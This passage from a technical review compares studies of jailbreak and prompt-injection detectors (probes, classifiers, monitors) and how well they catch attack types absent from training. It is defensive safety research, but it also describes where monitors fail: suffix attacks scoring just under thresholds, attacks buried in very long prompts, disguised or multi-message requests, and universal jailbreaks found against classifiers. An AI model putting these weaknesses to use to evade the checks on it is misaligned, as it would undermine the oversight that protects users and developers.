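Recall on left-out datasets also varied in ways that attack type doesn't explain. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. The same probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

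Fomin also left out whole categories of attack, which is closer to a leave-one-family-out test. The table compares this with leaving out one dataset at a time.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |

Harmful requests were much harder to detect when training contained no other dataset of them. For the other two categories, removing the related datasets made almost no further difference. Those datasets may have shared little that the probe could use, so that training on one barely helped with another. The jailbreak result is harder to interpret because some of the mixed datasets, which were not part of that category, also contain jailbreaks that probably stayed in training.

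### When the attack is familiar but the setting is new

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compares detectors in a way that separates the wording of an attack from the text around it. Liu tested 15 released prompt-injection detectors, setting each one's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless text in each benchmark. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

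PIGuard's training data included 1,116 emails, tables and code answers from BIPIA, but not the attacks in the test. It also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside a tool's output. Liu placed all 62 in product names returned by τ-bench, a customer service simulation. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine.

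Training on an attack's exact wording therefore gave no visible advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. The small difference in the other direction probably means nothing, since one group had only nine attacks. Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on both agent simulations, caught 82.2% of injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Liu searched the main public sources of its training data and found none of the attacks from either test, but the data did contain other injections planted in documents and tool outputs.

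A classifier with high recall in a test like that of Hawkins and colleagues may therefore have lower recall in a new application. Removing a type of jailbreak from a collection leaves the format and source of the remaining text unchanged, and Liu's results suggest that format and source can matter more than whether a particular attack was in training.

Li and Liu trained the detector InjecGuard on near-misses, which were harmless texts containing trigger words. Liu found that PIGuard's scores matched InjecGuard's on every input. At its default threshold, PIGuard still flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, including a message confirming a password change. Near-misses built around trigger words evidently did not cover this kind of harmless text. Liu tested only released detectors, not a version trained without the near-misses, so the results don't show how the near-misses affected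 recall.

### Using a threshold on different harmless text

Unfamiliar harmless text can make recall on unseen attacks look better than it is. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, along with a perplexity filter, on 12 families of jailbreak. They set thresholds on one collection of harmless text and measured false alarms on others.

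One detector was a linear probe trained on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, none of them from the 12 attack families. The researchers set its threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then reset it using ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, with limits of 5% and 1%. Recall is averaged over the 12 families.

| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False alarms on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold, 5% | Recall, ToxicChat threshold, 1% |
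|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

With the Dolly threshold, the probe on Llama-2 caught 95% of jailbreaks it had never trained on, but it flagged about a fifth of real users' prompts. With false alarms on ToxicChat limited to 5%, it caught 71%, and with a limit of 1% it caught 36%. No detector based on internal signals had an average recall above 41.6% at the 1% limit.

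The Dolly threshold came from only 200 prompts, so some error was likely, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance would rarely push a 5% rate above about 9%. They suggest the difference also arose because the probe had trained on other Dolly prompts and scored prompts from that source lower than real users' prompts. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly.

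A test on unseen attacks can overstate recall if its harmless text comes from a source also used in training. A leave-one-family-out test uses the same harmless data for every attack family, which makes comparisons between families fair, but the false-positive rate in use may be several times higher than in the test.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks. Another of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts, and flags prompts whose pattern is unusual for harmless text. On Llama-2, its AUROC for one family of suffix attacks was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of them when the threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate. The missed attacks scored just below the threshold, so lowering it until the measured false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6% raised recall to 100%. On Llama-3, the AUROC was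 0.918 and recall was 0.2%.

In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model studied, at least one family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but recall below 20%.

### Adding one family can hide others

Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the harmful prompts that MTK uses for comparison, replacing 200 of them with examples that resembled the suffix attacks, and reset the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same prompts with ordinary harmful ones. The table gives recall with a 5% limit on false alarms, averaged over three sets of reference prompts.

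| Model | Suffix attacks, control | Suffix attacks, similar examples added | Other 11 families, control | Other 11 families, similar examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

With the new examples, the detector caught all the suffix attacks on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but its recall on the other attack families fell by six to seven points. On Mistral, recall on the other families collapsed and detection of suffix attacks did not improve.

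This is the closest result on language models to Ye, Chen and Zheng's finding that learning about one kind of anomaly can make a detector miss others. It may not apply to guards, because MTK flags unusual patterns instead of learning to predict a label. The researchers also replaced existing examples with examples of the new kind, so the detector lost some information.

### Whether any study also varied the near-misses

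None of the studies in this section ran the experiment needed to show how near-misses affect the detection of unseen attacks. It requires training four versions of the classifier for each attack family, with and without that family and with and without near-misses, then comparing their recall at the same false-positive rate on the same realistic traffic.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) describes a guard trained on pairs of documents, each with an attacked and a clean version of the same product description. The clean versions are matched negatives, but every type of attack appears in both training and testing, so the results don't show how well the guard detects new types. Most of the other papers do test new types but lack matched negatives.

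| Study | Attacks missing from training | Near-misses in training | Did the researchers vary the near-misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | One type of jailbreak at a time | None described | No |
| Nayan and colleagues | One attack method at a time | None described | No |
| Fomin | One dataset or category at a time | None identified as such | No |
| Liu | Different for each released detector | Trigger-word examples for PIGuard | No |
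| Tehabsim and colleagues, linear probe | All 12 jailbreak families | 200 harmless prompts from OR-Bench | No |
| *Can It Reach the Generator?* | None | Clean version of each attacked document | No |

Fomin removed harmless datasets from training to measure how often the classifier wrongly flagged examples from them. Leaving out all five harmless datasets together raised the false-positive rate on them from 5.8% to 9.5%. He did not test whether removing harmless data changed recall on a fixed set of unseen attacks.

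In the closest result, Kale and Vishwanath found that matched negatives reduced detection of unformatted attacks in new applications, but they kept the threshold unchanged. The application and the form of the attack also changed together, so the result doesn't show how near-misses would affect recall on a new attack family in a familiar application.

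## What helps against attacks that the training data did not contain?

Retraining on recent traffic works well when attacks change gradually, but it does little when a new kind appears suddenly. Companies that tested their own classifiers report that attacks become harder with broader training data, and also when the classifier reads the reply along with the prompt. Adding a score for unfamiliar text has produced a smaller gain.

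### Retraining on recent traffic

A classifier trained once becomes less effective as attackers change their methods. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where people shared and voted on wrappers, which are pieces of text that can be placed around any harmful request. The researchers sampled ten wrappers a day, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes, and put a different harmful request in each.

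One detector was trained on the first month of data, using a language model with 3 billion parameters, and then left unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers' remedy is self-training. Each week, the current detector labels that week's prompts. The researchers add the labeled prompts to the training data as if the labels were correct, then retrain the detector on everything collected so far. After the first month, this process needs no human labels.

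| Detector | Misses at a 1% false-positive rate | Misses at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The bound on recall for new outliers helps explain why frequent retraining works. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the attacks it trained on, and the distribution of attacks moves by a distance of 0.02 each week. After 40 weeks, the total distance could reach 0.8, and the bound would then guarantee a fixed detector a recall of only 19%. If the detector is retrained every week on correct labels, the distance stays at 0.02 and the guaranteed recall is 97%.

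Self-training retrains a detector on labels it assigned itself, so any attack it misses enters the training data labelled as harmless. If the detector recognises most new attacks, the correct labels outweigh these mistakes, but otherwise retraining reinforces the mistakes.

Piet and colleagues found limits to self-training when they started with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, a detector that was never retrained missed 4.5% of jailbreaks. Self-training reduced this to 2.7% when done weekly and 4.4% when done monthly, but did not reduce it when done every two months. Detectors retrained on human labels missed at most 0.4%.

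Retraining on only the half of the prompts that the detector was least certain about also failed. The miss rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly above the fixed detector's.

These results probably overstate how well self-training would work against determined attackers. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks used just 76 wrappers, so each wrapper appeared about 40 times on average, and a detector that recognised a wrapper's first uses would get many more examples of it to train on. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector, and they included only attacks that fit in one message.

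### A monitor for wholly new attacks

Self-training did not prepare the detector for a sudden change in attacks. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that their dataset did not contain. Among the attacks that produced harmful replies, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

They therefore built a separate monitor that looks for a jailbreak's effect instead of its wording.

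1. The monitor checks whether the model's reply is harmful. If not, it stops there.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the wrapper around it.
3. The monitor tries the wrapper with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm.
4. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classes the wrapper as a jailbreak.

The monitor detected 51% and 79% of the successful automated attacks. On the main dataset, at a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 95.9% of jailbreaks that produced harmful replies but only 81.5% of all attempts. It misses failed attempts because they produce no harmful reply for it to examine.

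The monitor needs a finished reply and then runs a model ten more times for each suspicious prompt, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for the training data than to blocking them immediately. It needs no training, and its miss rate stayed steady throughout the ten months.

### Retraining from a single example

Once a developer has found a new attack, one example may be enough to train against similar attacks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic, New York University and the research programme MATS, proposed this approach in *Rapid Response*. They took one example of each of six attack methods and had a language model write 1,000 variations per method, covering different harmful requests. They then fine-tuned a guard on these variations and on harmless prompts from WildChat, and set its threshold to keep the original refusal rate.

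With one example of each attack method, the success rate of new attacks using the same methods fell by 99.6%. The success rate of variants that changed the method in ways absent from the training data fell by 93.6%. If half of these variants had succeeded before, about 3% would succeed afterwards.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns for a filter to block. The filter worked nearly as well as the fine-tuned guard on the original methods but much less well on the variants, probably because it depended on the originals' wording. The guard refused few more harmless prompts after fine-tuning, but its training and test prompts both came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that adapting to this source may explain part of the result.

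The main drawback is that a new attack keeps working until someone notices it. The experiment also gave the guard examples of all six methods, so it doesn't show whether training on one new method would weaken detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues found such losses in a detector that compares prompts with known examples, so an operator should test each update on older attacks too.

### Generating broader training data

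A developer can also try to cover new attacks in advance by generating many kinds of example. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic wrote one list of harmful topics related to chemical weapons and another of topics the classifiers should allow. The second list has three parts:

- ordinary chemistry, such as school laboratory work and common medicines
- harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake identity document, which these classifiers are not meant to block
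- ordinary requests on other subjects, such as gardening advice

A language model writes prompts and replies for each topic, and another model removes accidental refusals. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases the examples, and disguises some with known jailbreak techniques. It also adds harmless text from contractors.

Anthropic found that, at a fixed false-positive rate, recall generally rose when classifiers were trained on more data or with more ways of transforming it. Larger classifiers also did better, and the larger ones that read prompts had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar disguises. In a separate test, the finished system cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%.

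#### What the harmless data contributed

Anthropic retrained the classifiers without the harmless examples generated from the written rules, but kept the contractors' pool. Including the generated examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Removing any one of the three groups of harmless topics also made the classifiers worse, especially those that read replies. No single group mattered most for both kinds of classifier.

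This supports the idea that training on harmless data can reduce missed attacks by lowering false alarms, which lets developers set a lower threshold for flagging text, because Anthropic set its thresholds partly by limiting false alarms on the near-misses in OR-Bench.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of near-misses, though. Gardening advice is not a near-miss for a chemical weapons classifier, and removing the generated examples also reduced the total amount of harmless training data. Anthropic reports only the overall gain, not the gain for each attack family, so it is unclear how much of it came from unseen attacks.

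#### Costs and human tests

The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Chemists would notice more refusals than most users. In chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model had not refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry exam questions and 26% of a more difficult set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness.

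Anthropic also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of Claude's traffic. Participants in the later public test found one universal jailbreak. Outsiders carried out these attacks, but Anthropic chose the questions and graded the answers, so the tests were not fully independent.

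### Reading the reply along with the prompt

A new disguise may make a prompt unrecognisable, but the attacker still wants much the same answer. A classifier that reads the reply can therefore catch attacks whose prompts are unlike any in its training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers that read replies did better on attacks with unfamiliar disguises than on those with familiar ones. Anthropic suggests this was because the disguises were new to the prompt classifier but not necessarily to the reply classifier, and because some of them made the model write worse replies that looked more suspicious.

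Attackers can respond by disguising the reply as well. Cunningham and colleagues designed their exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together, to make this harder. To reduce the compute it required, they first put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all conversations, then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe on the main model's activations.

| System | Computing, relative to older system | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
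|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The first row describes a new version of the older system, with thresholds that refused less traffic than the original's. Its compute figure is the extra compute the classifiers use on top of the main model's.

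In the final system, the probe forwards about 5.5% of conversations to a classifier fine-tuned from a small Claude model. The decision then depends on both scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

The probe's score and the classifier's score are both log-odds. In tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak conversations, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. The probe's ranking of the attacks differed more from the classifier's than a second classifier's ranking did, so the probe and the classifier could each correct some of the other's errors. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

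The savings are clearer than the gain in robustness. If the final system were as easy to attack as the older one, testers would have found an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries. A simple calculation that treats queries as independent gives about a 12% chance that they would have found one or none. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and for the two newest ones Anthropic replaced half of the eight test questions and changed the rewards.

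Skilled attackers could also do more than the paid testing showed. No participant found a jailbreak that got the system in the third row to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Government institutes in the UK and US and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of these systems, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report those results separately.

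### How Google's probes handled new conditions

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar combination of a probe and a stronger model for cyberattack requests, but their probes read only prompts. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations with several messages, then tested them on much longer prompts and on disguised requests, neither of which had appeared in training. They set the thresholds using separate validation data.

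The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to detect such requests. The first probe averages its score over the whole prompt. The second learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The third applies this learned weighting within every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest score.

| | Average probe | Weighted probe | Ten-token probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
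|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses: short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses: attacks over several messages | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses: existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses: attacks disguised by a language model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms: short security near-misses | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
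| False alarms: very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The first two probes missed most attacks in very long prompts, many of which had more than 900,000 tokens. The first probe failed because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, so a probe with a threshold of zero detects the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost −1, so the probe misses the same attack. A probe that uses the highest ten-token average scores both prompts 10.

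Using the highest score creates the opposite risk, because a long prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each stretch of text independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless prompt with 900,000 stretches would have a 59% chance of being flagged. One of Google's probes that used only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The ten-token probe avoided most of these false alarms.

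Training on long prompts also reduced the weighted probe's miss rate on such prompts from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The ten-token design gave similar results without the added expense, so changing what a probe computes can sometimes replace collecting new examples.

The better design helped much less against disguised requests. The ten-token probe missed 42.5% of requests that a language model had rewritten to hide their purpose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. The probe also missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several messages, although its training data included such conversations.

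When Flash classified only the 8% or so of prompts for which the probe's output was least certain, the weighted error was lower overall than for either alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The margins of error were wide, however.

Google got these results on its own model, although they informed the probes it now uses in its products. The training data included short security near-misses, and Kramár and colleagues don't report results for the same probes trained without them, so the results don't show whether near-misses made the probes better or worse at detecting unfamiliar attacks.

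### Adding a score for unfamiliar text

Google's system forwards prompts with middling scores, but an unfamiliar attack may get a confidently low one. A measure of unfamiliarity u(x), such as perplexity or Mahalanobis distance, can send such texts to review anyway:

review x if s(x) > τ or u(x) > κ

Here s(x) is the classifier's score, and τ and κ are thresholds. If the classifier has recall R and the second score catches a share m of the attacks it misses, the combined recall is

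R + (1 − R) · m

When two scores are combined, the false-positive rate is at most the sum of their separate rates. But the second score is of little use if it catches the same attacks as the first, even if its recall is high.

Feng and colleagues tested such a combination on unsafe conversations. Recall rose from 39% to 45%, a net gain equal to about a tenth of the cases the guard had missed.

Piet and colleagues combined their detector with the monitor that looks for harmful effects, which has a similar purpose to an unfamiliarity score. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. About 57% of those misses produced harmful replies, and the monitor caught three-quarters of these, so m was about 0.43. Combining the two raised recall from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

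That is a poor trade-off on familiar traffic. In a batch of a million messages containing 100 attacks, it would add about 1,000 false alarms, and it would catch only about one extra attack in every ten such batches. It would be much more useful against new attacks like the automated ones, where the monitor caught about five times as many successful attempts as the detector.

Anthropic's final system also combines two scores, one from a probe and one from a classifier, but both were trained on similar labelled data. Although they make different errors, both may miss a kind of attack that the data doesn't contain. A score for how unfamiliar an input is, fitted only to harmless traffic, would not depend on which attacks the developer had collected.

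If an unfamiliarity score flagged 1% of a million messages, people would have 10,000 to read. Sending them to a second classifier instead would be cheaper. In Anthropic's system, forwarding another 1% of traffic would increase the second classifier's workload by less than a fifth. But that classifier must also recognise the attack. If the score flags 60% of new attacks and the second classifier catches half of those, the two together catch only 30%.

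Harmless near-misses could make an unfamiliarity score, which measures how much a text differs from ordinary text, less useful. If a developer includes them in the data that defines ordinary text, attacks that resemble them will also look more ordinary. The developer could instead use near-misses to train the classifier and fit the unfamiliarity score only to real traffic, but rare harmless questions would then go to review more often.
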